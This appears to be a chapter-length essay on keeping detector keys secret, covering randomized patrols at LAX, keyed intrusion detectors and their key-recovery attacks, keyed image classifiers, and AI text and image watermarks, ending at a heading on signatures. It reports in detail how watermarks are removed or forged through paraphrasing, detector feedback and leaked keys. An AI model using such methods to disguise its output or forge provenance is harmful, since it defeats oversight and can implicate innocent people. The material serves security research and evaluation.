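A toxin's gene can't serve as a key, because nobody can replace it after a leak. Most detectors hold nothing so dangerous, and if each of them had a key, people who want to publish the design and people who want to hide the details could largely agree. The operator would publish everything except the key, reviewers would look for mistakes, and an evader who had read it all would still lack the key. The key would have to be easy for its owner to replace and stay secret when the detector is queried, as Carlini and colleagues require of any secret in a defence. Inspectors who choose at random where to look come closest to meeting these conditions. Researchers have also given intrusion detectors and image classifiers secret ways of reading their input, with much less certain results.

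### Random inspection

Suppose one guard has to protect a main gate and a side gate. An attacker gains 2 by getting through the main gate, 1 by getting through the side gate, and 0 by meeting the guard. If the guard always stands at the main gate, the attacker uses the side gate and gains 1. Choosing the guard's gate by a coin toss each morning is no better, because the attacker then tries the main gate and gains 2 half the time, an average of 1.

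The guard can do better with uneven odds. If the guard covers the main gate with probability $p$, the attacker expects $2(1-p)$ there and $p$ at the side gate. The guard wants the larger of these to be as small as possible, which happens when they are equal:

$$2(1-p) = p, \qquad p = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The attacker now expects 2/3 at either gate. The guard could publish these odds without losing anything, because an attacker who reads them learns only that both gates are equally good.

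The day's draw, however, has to stay secret. An attacker who learns it goes to the empty gate, which is the side gate on two days out of three and the main gate on the third. The expected gain is then 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, twice as much as before. It is also more than the 1 that the attacker would get from a guard who never moved, so a leaky lottery can be worse than no lottery. If the draw leaks on a share $q$ of days, the attacker expects

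$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1-q) + \tfrac{4}{3}q = \tfrac{2}{3}(1+q),$$

which is below 1 as long as the draw leaks on fewer than half of the days.

This secret meets both conditions. The guard draws again the next morning, so a leak does only one day's damage. An attacker who walks past every day for a year can work out that the guard is at the main gate about two-thirds of the time, which was already public, but can't tell where the guard will be tomorrow. Chakrabarti and Strauss imagined groups probing the CAPS airport profile by making harmless journeys, and such groups would learn nothing useful here.

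The example assumes that getting caught matters. If the guard only turned the attacker away, the attacker could try the main gate every morning and would get in on the third day on average. Spammers are in roughly this position. If the ordinary filter misses a spam campaign, a mail provider that gives a random tenth of messages an extra check stops at most a tenth of the campaign, unless it also blocks the sender after catching a message.

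### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began a trial of ARMOR, a program that decides where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport. From November it also scheduled dog patrols in the terminals. The police don't have enough officers to watch every road and terminal all the time. They had previously rotated the checkpoints in a cycle with some random changes, but people are bad at producing random sequences. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) reports that the old schedules never repeated a checkpoint two days in a row. Anyone who noticed this could see a checkpoint on a road and expect that road to be open the next day.

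ARMOR solves a larger version of the problem with the two gates, as Pita, Jain and colleagues, in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008), explain. The police choose a probability $x_i$ for each possible combination $i$ of checkpoints. They may face several types of attacker, such as smugglers and well-financed terrorists, who value the targets differently. Let $p_l$ be the probability that an attacker is of type $l$, and let $j_l(x)$ be the road that suits this type best once the attacker knows all the probabilities. ARMOR then looks for the probabilities that maximise

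$$\sum_l p_l \sum_i x_i \, R^{\,l}_{i,\,j_l(x)},$$

where $R^{\,l}_{ij}$ is how good or bad it is for the police if they set up combination $i$ and an attacker of type $l$ takes road $j$. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, meaning that one side commits itself first and the other responds. The school that publishes a minimum number of books plays the same kind of game with parents, except that the school commits to a fixed rule and the police commit to a lottery.

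Once ARMOR has the probabilities, it draws a schedule. Pita and colleagues give an example with two checkpoints and three roads, of which A and B are valuable and C hardly matters. A likely solution would put the checkpoints on A and B 70% of the time, on A and C 15% of the time, and on B and C 15% of the time. A and B would then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and C 30% of the time. C needs some coverage because an attacker who knew it was never guarded could use it without risk.

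The researchers published the equations, while the police kept some of the inputs confidential. The 2008 paper seems to disclose one of these inputs. It gives four as the number of attacker types that the police considered necessary, then a page later uses two in an example because the actual number is "secure information". The slip does little harm because ARMOR doesn't rely on hiding such details. An attacker with all the inputs could at most calculate the probabilities, and ARMOR chooses those probabilities on the assumption that the attacker already knows them.

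A bigger danger is that officers will undermine the randomization. They need to be able to force or forbid a checkpoint, for instance when they have a tip about a particular road, but frequent changes would bring back the human patterns that ARMOR was meant to remove. The program therefore warns them when they force an unlikely combination or forbid a likely one. According to Jain and colleagues, the officers chose not to change its schedules.

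Jain and colleagues also simulated an attacker who watches the checkpoints for up to 100 days and looks for simple patterns. ARMOR's method did better than a cyclic schedule or a random schedule that never ran the same checkpoint two days in a row. In a separate simulation, three dog teams assigned with the program's weights outperformed six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability. These results depend on estimated payoffs, and the simulated attackers behave much as they do in ARMOR's model, so ARMOR was likely to do well.

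The evidence from the airport is weaker. By January 2009, ARMOR's checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles. Checkpoints detected 30 drug offences in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR, but the number of checkpoints varied, and Jain and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison. The people caught with drugs had also probably not studied the checkpoint schedule, so these detections are weak evidence of how ARMOR performs against attackers who have. A proper trial would have to alternate between the old and new methods for months while the number of travellers, the economy and the attackers stayed the same, and attackers might respond to the alternation. The argument that ARMOR resists informed attackers is therefore mostly mathematical.

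The mathematics doesn't account for scouts. A checkpoint is visible as soon as it opens, so a scout who phones from the road can give an attacker that day's draw. The police can limit the damage by moving checkpoints before the scout's report is of much use, and ARMOR already scheduled the dogs hour by hour.

### A secret way of reading network traffic

A random schedule determines where a detector checks. A secret could also change how the detector interprets the data, which would help where it has to examine everything. Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle for Intrusion Detection*, tried this with a program that monitors web servers for attacks.

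The program cuts each incoming request into "words" at certain characters, called delimiters, such as spaces, slashes and full stops. During training it stores every word that appears in ordinary traffic. After 96 hours the list had about 33,000 words and had almost stopped growing. The program then gives each new packet of data a score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{words not on the list}}{\text{all words in the packet}}.$$

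A packet with 20 words, 2 of them unfamiliar, scores 10. Most ordinary packets scored below 10, while every packet in 15 test attacks scored at least 55. An alarm set at 20 would have caught all the attacks and raised a few false alarms a day.

An informed attacker can try to lower the score by filling the free space in an attack with familiar words. Mrdovic and Perunicic did this by hand for four variants of one attack, and the scores fell from 76–79 to 45–59. Those scores were still too high to pass, but a more careful attacker might have lowered them further.

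Their remedy was to keep the delimiters secret. The delimiters don't have to be punctuation marks, since any set of characters will cut ordinary traffic into pieces that recur. With a slash and a full stop as delimiters, "news/today.html" becomes "news", "today" and "html". With the letters "e" and "t", it becomes "n", "ws/", "oday.h" and "ml". If an attacker pads a request with words that are familiar under one set of delimiters, the padding may break into unfamiliar fragments under another.

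Mrdovic and Perunicic tested several randomly drawn sets and reported two in detail, one of 20 characters and one of 15. The word lists grew to about 42,000 and 50,000 entries, but detection was about as good as before, and no attack packet scored below 55. The padded attacks scored higher than the originals under both keys. With the 20-character key, the range rose from 55–67 to 62–68.

This secret is easy to replace. Every site can have its own set of delimiters, and learning a new word list takes only minutes, provided the site has kept recent records of clean traffic. The random sets came from a range of 119 characters, which allows about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> different sets of 20, or about 74 bits in Shannon's terms. But Mrdovic and Perunicic tested their keys only against padding prepared for the standard delimiters, not against an attacker who tries to learn the key by watching how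 the detector responds.

### How the intrusion keys fell

Mrdovic later developed the idea into KIDS (Keyed Intrusion Detection System), presented in 2010, in which both the learned model and the score depend on the key. Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015), in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, found that an attacker who can send requests and get feedback on them can recover the key with a few queries. They demonstrated this under two sets of assumptions about the attacker and concluded that KIDS was not as secure as claimed.

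A large number of possible keys gives no protection if the attacker can learn the key in pieces. A lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but if each wheel clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries. The same holds for the 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> sets of delimiters. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so in theory 75 answers could be enough to single out one set. If the detector reported its score as a whole number from 0 to 100, the theoretical minimum would be 12. (These minimums are simple arithmetic, not results from Tapiador and colleagues.)

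The obvious defense is therefore to deny attackers feedback. A site can do this by having the detector silently alert its staff, like Swire's hidden camera, instead of blocking requests. The site could also change its delimiters often enough to make the detector's earlier answers useless. That would work only if the site replaced each key before an attacker could recover it, and the few queries needed to recover one may take very little time.

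A keyed version of Anagram, another well-known intrusion detector, failed in the same way as KIDS. Anagram looks for unfamiliar short runs of consecutive bytes, and its designers suggested using a secret random mask to make its processing of each packet harder to predict. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) reports that an attacker who can send chosen inputs for a short time can recover the mask, and can then evade the detector more easily than if the designers had never added one. In the example of the guard at the two gates, a leaked draw helps the attacker only until the next morning, whereas a recovered mask helps until somebody changes it. The paper also proposes a simple countermeasure to its own attack, so the result applies to the suggested form of randomisation and not to every possible one.

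### Classifiers that see scrambled pictures

Image classifiers offer a different place to put a key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed scrambling every picture with a secret transformation before the classifier sees it. If $P(\mathbf{x}, k)$ is the picture $\mathbf{x}$ scrambled with key $k$, and $E$ is a neural network that gives each class a score, the system's answer is

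$$D(\mathbf{x}) = \arg\max_{j} \; E\big(P(\mathbf{x},k)\big)_j,$$

the class with the highest score. In the experiments, the key was simply a random order for the pixels. The test pictures measured 28 by 28 pixels, so there were 784 pixels to rearrange and more than 10<sup>1,930</sup> ways to do it. The network trained on pictures scrambled in the same way and learned to recognise them in that form.

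The attacker is allowed to know the network's architecture, the kind of transformation, and all the training and test data, and to see the system's answer for any picture. Only the key and the scrambled version of the picture are secret. Taran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who saw the scrambled version could easily find the key, so the system has to run on a protected server or a special chip.

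They tested the idea on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. They used two methods of altering pictures to cause errors. FGSM is fast and fairly crude, while the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works. They ran three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The table shows the percentage of the first 1,000 test pictures that each classifier got wrong.

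| Pictures and attack | Ordinary classifier, unaltered | Ordinary classifier, attacked | Keyed classifier, unaltered | Keyed classifier, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, FGSM | 1.0 | 92.1 | 1.4 | 18.0 |
| Digits, Carlini–Wagner | 1.0 | about 100 | 3.0 | 8.6–14.5 |
| Clothing, FGSM | 8.6 | 60.6 | 11.2 | 27.5 |
| Clothing, Carlini–Wagner | 7.5 | about 100 | 11.5 | 12.1–13.5 |

The improvement is large, with a somewhat higher error rate on unaltered pictures. But the experiment gave the attacker less than the rules allowed. Both attacks need a network's gradients, which an attacker can't calculate for the keyed classifier without the key. Taran and colleagues appear to have made the altered pictures with an ordinary classifier and then shown them to the keyed one. That tests whether an attack prepared on one classifier works on another, but not whether an attacker could succeed by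 submitting pictures to the keyed classifier, seeing which ones it gets wrong, and adjusting the next attempt.

Such a person may never need the key. From outside, the scrambling and the network together are an ordinary classifier that takes a normal picture and gives an answer, so an attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the order of the pixels. Taran and colleagues knew of attacks that use only a classifier's answers, but left them to future work, along with more complex pictures.

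In later tests, MELON, the language-model defence with a hidden prompt, failed badly even against an attacker who had not been told how it worked. Prompts and images are very different, so we can infer little from this about how often a scrambled image classifier would fail. But it does suggest that designers should test a hidden element against an attacker who can query the detector repeatedly.

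The key may still limit the damage from an attack. Taran and colleagues imagine giving every self-driving car its own key. Someone who buys a car can test its classifier endlessly and may extract the key from the chip, but that key won't work for any other car. Apple's NeuralHash had no such protection, because every phone carried the same network. However, the manufacturer would have to train a separate classifier for each car, and the buyer might still find an alteration that fools many of these classifiers.

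### When one evasion fits every key

Like the spam threshold drawn afresh for each message, a secret can satisfy both of Carlini and colleagues' conditions and still do little good. In an extreme case, the operator of a spam filter that adds up one weight per word secretly shuffles the order of the words before training. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the message's features, $\mathbf{w}$ their weights and $\Pi$ the shuffle. Ordinary training will learn the same weights in the new order, $\Pi\mathbf{w}$, and because the shuffle rearranges both lists in the same way,

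$$(\Pi\mathbf{w})^\top (\Pi\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}.$$

The shuffle doesn't change the verdict on any message. The operator can replace this key at any time, and no number of queries will reveal it, because every key produces the same verdicts. For the same reason, the key protects nothing, and "che4p" gets through whichever order the operator draws.

The image classifiers of Taran and colleagues avoid this extreme because their networks rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels. Scrambling separates the neighbours, so networks trained with different keys have to rely on different patterns. This probably also explains some of the lost accuracy. Some alterations still fool the keyed classifier. FGSM raised its error rate by about 16 percentage points on both sets of pictures, whereas the most careful version of the Carlini–Wagner attack raised it by less than 1 point on clothing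 and about 6 on digits. An evader who doesn't know the key may therefore do better with a crude change than with a small one fitted to a particular classifier.

Accuracy limits how much the keyed versions can differ on ordinary messages. If two versions of a filter each judge 97% of these messages correctly, they can disagree on at most 6% of them. They may disagree much more often on the unusual messages that spammers write, and the key is useful only to the extent that they disagree on those.

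If the detector draws a new key for every item and no answer helps with the next draw, the evader can do no better on a single attempt than

$$\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; \Pr_k\left[\mathbf{x} \text{ passes under key } k\right],$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ ranges over all the items that would serve the evader's purpose. For the shuffled spam filter this is 1. For a detector that keeps one key, it is only where the evader starts, and each answer may improve the odds.

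Suppose a mail provider trains ten filters and the spammer's best disguise fools seven of them. If the provider picks one filter and uses it all year, the spammer may have to try a few disguises, but the first that passes will keep passing for the rest of the year. If the provider instead picks a filter at random for each message, the spammer can't succeed more than 70% of the time, however much testing they do. The same calculation applies to DNA screening that checks randomly chosen stretches of a sequence, and to watermark keys.

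Most spammers would be happy with a 70% success rate. The provider could stop this disguise completely by running all ten filters on every message, but that would take more computing and probably send more legitimate mail to the junk folder. Random choice makes sense when a defender can't check everything, as with one guard and two gates, and when a single failure does the attacker serious harm. It doesn't help the provider catch a message that all ten filters would miss.

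## How much does access to a detector help an attacker? Evidence from AI watermarks

Image classifiers with secret keys have to judge pictures that other people made, so a key can change only how the classifier processes them. A watermark gives its owner more control, because the company that checks the text also produces it. The company generates a secret key, has its model leave a pattern in the text that depends on the key, and later looks for that pattern. Researchers can give a test attacker the algorithm, some marked samples, the detector's answers or the key, and measure how much each one helps. The attacker may want to remove the mark, so that machine-made text passes as human, or to forge it, perhaps to make a chatbot's developer look responsible for a libel. These two goals require very different amounts of information.

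### How a keyed text watermark works

Much of the research starts from a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but it is simpler to treat every token as a word. The scheme has three steps:

1. Before the model writes each word, a program combines the secret key with the word or words just before it, and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into favoured words and the rest. The division looks random to anyone without the key.
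2. The generator adds a small bonus to the score of every favoured word, then picks the next word in the usual way.
3. To check a text, the detector uses the same key to work out which words the scheme favoured at each position, and counts how many of them appear.

A typical bonus multiplies a favoured word's odds by about 7.4. If the model is equally likely to call a morning "grey" or "windy", and the scheme favours "grey", the chance of "grey" rises from 50% to about 88%. The bonus has much less effect when the model has effectively no choice. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next. If the model gives a 99.9% chance to a word that the scheme doesn't favour, the bonus only lowers that to about 99.3%. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry weaker marks than essays.

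Let $g$ be the number of favoured words in a text of $T$ words, and let $c$ be the share of the vocabulary that the scheme favours at each position. A person writing without the key would hit about $cT$ favoured words by chance, so the detector measures how far the count exceeds that:

$$z = \frac{g - cT}{\sqrt{c(1-c)T}}.$$

Suppose a text has 200 words, the scheme favours half of the vocabulary, and the detector counts 130 favoured words. An unmarked text would have about 100 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.07, so $z$ is 30/7.07, or about 4.24. An unmarked text would score this high roughly once in 90,000 times.

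The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much knowing the favoured words helps an attacker. Suppose the detector flags any text that scores above 3.09, as about one unmarked text in a thousand does. To remove the mark, an attacker has to bring the count down from 130 to 121. An attacker who can see which words are favoured needs to swap only nine of them for unfavoured ones, while one who can't has to replace about 60 words at random, because 65% of the words in the text are favoured and so are half of the replacements. A paraphrasing program can do that in seconds, though it would be tedious by hand.

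To forge the mark, an attacker has to take 200 human words, about 100 of them favoured, and raise the number of favoured words to 122. An attacker who knows which words are favoured needs 22 swaps. One who doesn't will make no progress on average, however much they rewrite. (These figures ignore that changing a word also changes the favoured list for the words after it, which makes it even easier to remove the mark without knowing the list.) Secrecy therefore makes removal somewhat harder and forgery very difficult.

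### What Google published and what it kept

In 2024, Google DeepMind described a different method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature*. It chooses each word by a knockout tournament instead of giving some words a bonus. Suppose the model draws four candidates for the next word from its usual probabilities and gets "damp", "grey", "windy" and "grey" again. The key and the preceding words give every word a 0 or a 1 for each round. In the first round "damp" and "windy" have a 1 and "grey" has a 0, so "damp" beats one "grey" and "windy" beats the other. In the second round "windy" has a 1 and "damp" has a 0, so the model writes "windy". The detector can later work out that "windy" had a 1 in both rounds, an average of 1, whereas a word chosen without the key would average 0.5. A common setting is 30 rounds, which would need about a billion candidates, so the software calculates the winner without drawing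 them.

The key is as likely to give a 1 to one candidate word as to another, so averaged over all possible keys, each word keeps the probability the model gave it. Google watermarked some of the responses from its chatbot, Gemini, and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Google published the algorithm and code, and Columbia Journalism Review reported that developers can use SynthID in their own models for free. But Google kept secret the keys it uses to mark its own output. A developer can therefore run the same kind of tournament with a new key, but can't use it to recognise or imitate Gemini's text. Anthropic says Claude's mark is a version of SynthID-Text, and OpenAI published a technical report on its own method, textGrain, in October 2026. All three companies have explained the general design and kept the key secret, roughly as Kerckhoffs advised.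 However, *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta et al., 2026) notes that the exact versions Anthropic and OpenAI run are not public.

### Attackers who know nothing about the mark

Anyone can ask a second language model to rephrase a marked text. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how often this removes TextSeal, a watermark from Meta, where most of the researchers were based. They marked 1,000 answers written by the model Qwen2.5-7B, averaging 360 tokens, and set the detector to flag one unmarked text in a thousand. Rephrasing by a smaller Qwen model removed the mark from 82% of the texts. Models from two other families removed it from 98.5% and 99.1%, though one of them changed the text much more. Replacing a random tenth of the words removed the mark from only 6.7%.

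Image watermarks are vulnerable too. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a program that removes image watermarks without knowing which scheme made them and without querying a detector. They reasoned that any mark able to survive cropping and compression must rely on certain broad statistical properties of a picture, so disturbing those properties should damage every such mark. For the most resistant scheme they tested, the detector still found the mark in 43% of the altered pictures, but a detector that misses more than half of them is of little use against people trying to evade it. The result matters because OpenAI, Google and others have committed to marking their AI-generated images, as the security company Malwarebytes points out.

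An operator can't prevent either attack by keeping secrets, since neither attack uses any. A fair measure of a disclosure's harm is therefore how much it adds to what a blind attacker can already do. A disclosure can add little to the removal of text marks, which blind attackers already do well. It could help much more with forgery, because blind attempts in the tests by Milis and colleagues succeeded at most 0.4% of the time.

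### What the algorithm and marked samples add

People can collect marked text by using the chatbot. Carmona and colleagues studied an attacker who has such samples and has read the published design, but has neither the key nor access to the detector. They argue that the design mainly helps the attacker choose between removing the mark and forging it. If the list of favoured words depends on several preceding words, each list comes up too rarely for anyone to learn it from samples, but rewording a sentence changes the lists, so the detector checks for the wrong words. If the list never changes, the mark survives rewording, but a forger can identify the favoured words because the model uses them unusually often.

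Their results for texts by a small model, OPT-1.3B, fit this account well. The table shows how often the genuine detector accepted the best forger's texts, and how much the most damaging edit reduced the detector's ability to tell marked from unmarked text.

| Scheme | What selects the favoured words | Forgeries accepted | Signal lost to editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | Several preceding words | 6% | 66% |
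| Maryland, longer context | Several preceding words | 5% | 93% |
| Maryland, short context | One preceding word | 94% | 37% |
| Unigram | Nothing, since the list is fixed | 100% | 15% |
| KeyedLex | Grammar of the previous sentence | 33% | 53% |

The detector accepted 5% of unmarked texts in this test, so the forgers did no better than chance against the longer Maryland version and hardly better against SynthID-Text. The researchers rank KeyedLex, their own proposal, first because they judge each scheme by the worse of its two results. This treats a lost mark and a false accusation as equally bad, although they call forgery the more damaging attack. An operator who mainly fears false accusations would prefer SynthID-Text. With a larger model, Mistral-7B, the detector accepted 56% of KeyedLex forgeries and 9% of SynthID-Text ones.

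KeyedLex also directly measures how much publishing a design helps a forger. It sorts sentences into four groups by their grammar and gives each group its own secret list. A forger who had to guess the grouping succeeded 30% of the time. When the researchers supplied the real grouping, the figure rose to 33%, and when they supplied the secret lists, it rose to 56%. The lists, which serve as the key, therefore helped the forger far more than the rest of the design did. The algorithm might not stay secret for long anyway, because outsiders can identify the type of an undisclosed watermark with a few queries to the model, according to earlier work that Carmona and colleagues cite.

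In 2024 Nikola Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported that samples costing under $50 could teach them enough about several schemes to forge or remove their marks more than 80% of the time, on average. The attack's success depends heavily on the watermark's settings. Milis and colleagues repeated it on TextSeal and forged most of their test texts when the watermark's favoured words depended on the two preceding tokens, but succeeded at most 3% of the time when they depended on three.

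A long random key doesn't guarantee this kind of resistance if the scheme uses it badly. In *Toward Breaking Watermarks in Distortion-free Large Language Models*, Reynolds, Obitayo and colleagues (2025) attacked a method whose key is a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. In their simplified version, with a vocabulary of two symbols, the model writes one symbol at each position if the secret number is above a certain probability, and the other if it isn't. An attacker who knows that probability can tell from each sample whether the secret number is above or below it, and can narrow the number down much as the spammer narrowed down the hidden threshold.

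With a very small model, OPT-125M, text forged with the estimated key was detectable after about 20 symbols, the same as text made with the real key. If 5% of the attacker's samples were corrupt, detection took more than 45 symbols. This is a proof of concept, and Reynolds and colleagues left the full vocabulary to later work. Their attacker also knows the model's probabilities, which a commercial provider doesn't have to reveal. The attack therefore isn't evidence that anyone can recover the key to SynthID-Text, which puts its key through a function designed to hide it.

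In 2024, Qi Pang and colleagues described a forgery they called piggybacking, which needs only one marked sample and works whatever the key. The attacker takes a genuine marked text and alters a few words to change its meaning. In the 200-word example, reversing the meaning might take three changes. These changes also disturb the lists for the words that follow, but even if they remove six favoured words in total, $z$ is still about 3.4 and the detector still flags the text. A mark that survives ordinary editing will usually survive a few malicious changes too. A detected watermark is therefore reasonable evidence that a model helped produce a text, but poor evidence that the model wrote a particular sentence.

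It is still unclear whether anyone has managed a more serious forgery of Google's image watermark. In April 2026 a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID for images well enough to remove marks from generated pictures and insert them into others. Google denied it. In *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, a report for The Verge, Weatherbed answered "Kind of, but not really." Removal would be unsurprising after UnMarker, but reliable insertion would be a much bigger problem, because people could discredit a real photograph by making it look AI-generated. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, anyone can check a picture for the mark through Gemini, Search or Chrome, so outsiders can test at least part of such a claim themselves.

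### What the detector's answers and its key add

Companies have kept text detectors private partly because they assume that a public one would greatly help attackers. Milis and colleagues say nobody had measured how much. They compared three situations: the attacker has no detector, the attacker can ask a detector for a yes-or-no verdict, or the company has published everything, including the key, so the attacker can see every word's score. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced the wrong verdict for the Maryland scheme and Gumbel-max. Scott Aaronson proposed Gumbel-max in 2022. Like SynthID-Text, it uses the key to choose among words without changing their average probabilities.

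| Attack | Scheme | No detector | Verdict only | Everything public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | Gumbel-max | 70.4 | 81.4 | 99.9 |
| Removal by rephrasing | Maryland | 90.1 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | Gumbel-max | 1.5 | 1.6 | 72.2 |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | Maryland | 8.6 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Forgery by rephrasing | Gumbel-max | 0.0 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
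| Forgery by rephrasing | Maryland | 0.4 | 1.1 | 78.6 |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | Gumbel-max | 0.2 | 0.3 | 56.3 |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | Maryland | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Seeing the detector's verdict raised the rephrasing attacker's success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points, mostly because the attacker could tell when to stop. The attacker can try a gentle paraphrase first and a heavier one only if the detector still finds the mark, so the final text also differs slightly less from the original. The benefit is real but modest for an attacker who already succeeded 70% or 90% of the time. The success rate for forgery was only slightly above the false alarm rate, presumably because each extra attempt is another chance to succeed by luck.

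Publishing everything made forgery, which had almost never worked, succeed more than half of the time with at least one method against each scheme. It also let an attacker remove the Gumbel-max mark while changing only a tenth of the words, which blind attackers could hardly ever do. That is much better than a paraphrase for someone who wants to keep a carefully written text nearly intact.

An intermediate option is for the detector to report how confident it is. This reveals nearly as much as publishing everything, because an attacker can compare the scores for two versions of a text and estimate how much one word contributed. The spam filter in the earlier example had the same weakness. Comparing versions takes at least twice as many queries, so limiting queries would help, but hiding the score is safer.

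The finding about verdicts deserves some caution because the simulated attackers used verdicts only to decide when to stop or to keep trying until something passed. When a text's score is right at the threshold, a change that flips the verdict also reveals something about the words changed, and an attacker with enough queries might build on this. Milis and colleagues suggest limiting queries, or answering by coin flip when a score is close to the threshold, but did not test either measure. The near-zero forgery rate is therefore encouraging for a service that restricts its users, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do with unlimited free queries.

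If the key itself leaks, the provider can draw a new one, but this protects only text written afterwards. The provider still needs the old key to recognise older documents, and whoever stole it can go on producing text that seems to date from before the leak. Changing keys regularly shortens the period each theft affects, but the provider then has to check every suspicious text against more keys, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If each key wrongly flags one text in a thousand, a provider with 12 independent keys will wrongly flag about 12 in a thousand unless it raises the threshold.

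### Why anyone wants public detection

A provider might prefer to keep its detector private because public access makes watermarks slightly easier to remove, although removal is already easy. But the public learns little from a watermark that only its provider can detect. A teacher who wants to know whether a chatbot wrote an essay would have to ask each provider separately and could not check the answers. Milis and colleagues add that AI agents now send messages on people's behalf, usually without anyone trying to remove the watermark, and that a recipient may reasonably want to know whether a person or an agent wrote an email.

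A detector can be valuable even if a determined forger could avoid it, because many people who spread a false picture didn't make it and don't know it carries a mark. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, fact-checkers at Snopes used SynthID to show that a widely shared picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in hospital was AI-generated. The mark had survived as people passed screenshots around on Reddit and X.

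European law has made the question more pressing. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers serving the EU market to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, with a transition period for older models. Article 50 also requires marking methods to be interoperable as far as technically feasible. Anthropic is one of about 190 signatories to a code of practice on how to comply. The company applies its marks wherever it offers Claude, not only in Europe, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

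A legal duty to mark text does not settle who can use the detector. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some companies that must check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. OpenAI offers wider access for other media. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced a public tool that checks images, and the company later added audio and opened the tool to other developers' software. OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU in October 2026.

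Wider access also creates a problem unrelated to attackers, because more people may misread the results. Axios points out that a press office may write a release itself, use Claude only to tidy or translate it, and find that the result carries a mark. Anthropic warns that a mark shows only that Claude may have processed the content, and that the absence of one doesn't prove a human wrote it. An angry reader or a hurried teacher may be less likely than a regulator to remember these limits. A public detector therefore needs a clear explanation of what a positive result means, whatever its operator decides about keys.

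### Publishing half of the key

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise, adapted from a 1990s idea for watermarking video. The provider has two keys. For each word it generates, the system picks one key at random and uses it to influence the choice, so each key carries about half of the signal. The provider publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other key secret. On unedited text, the public key alone recognised 91% of the watermarked answers, compared with 98.3% for both keys together.

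The private key also helps to reveal tampering. In an honest text, marked or not, neither key should have an advantage over the other. If $s^{\text{pub}}_t$ and $s^{\text{priv}}_t$ are the scores of word $t$ under the two keys, the provider calculates

$$D = \sum_t \left(s^{\text{pub}}_t - s^{\text{priv}}_t\right).$$

An attacker who uses the public detector pushes $D$ below zero when removing the mark and above zero when forging it. To judge whether $D$ is suspiciously large, the provider randomly flips the signs of the individual differences 50,000 times and counts how often the total is at least as extreme as the real one. This works because swapping the two keys at any position makes no statistical difference in a text that was not produced by such an attack.

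Before any attack, an unmarked text would show as much evidence of a watermark as a typical marked answer only once in about 6 million times under the public key and once in 10 million under the private key. After an informed attacker changed a tenth of the words, there was no evidence left under the public key, but an unmarked text would still match the evidence under the private key only about once in 13,000 times.

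Publishing half of the key and keeping the other half private works rather well against removal. When attackers could see every public score and changed 20% of the words, they fooled the public detector 99.9% of the time, but only 2.9% of the texts also got past the private checks. Blind attackers who changed the same share of words got 26.9% past all the checks, because they damaged both halves equally. Informed attackers did better only when they made few changes. At 10% of the words, they got 32.4% of their texts past all the checks, against 6.7% for blind attackers. These success rates against the full set of checks are all far below the 98% or 99% that a blind attacker can achieve by rephrasing with another model, so publishing half of the key adds little to the problem of removal.

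Forgery remains more worrying. Attackers who changed 20% of the words in human-written answers fooled the public detector 99.3% of the time, and 18.8% of their texts also passed the private checks. That rate rose to 44.7% when attackers knew about the private checks and tried to raise the public score enough to fool the detector without creating an obvious imbalance. Milis and colleagues describe the provider's liability as "real but bounded". This is fair for removal, but a forgery rate of about 45% is not very reassuring to somebody accused because of a forged document.

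The private checks also protect only the people who can use them. A newspaper with only the public detector would have accepted nearly all of the forged texts in that experiment, and would learn of the tampering only by asking the provider or a licensed partner. These results assume that the public detector shows a score for every word, which Milis and colleagues treat as the worst case. They expect a real service to give only a verdict, which was of little use to forgers in their tests. Withholding scores is therefore the main protection for ordinary users, and the second key is best seen as a backup for the provider and its partners.

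### Signatures and zero-knowledge proofs

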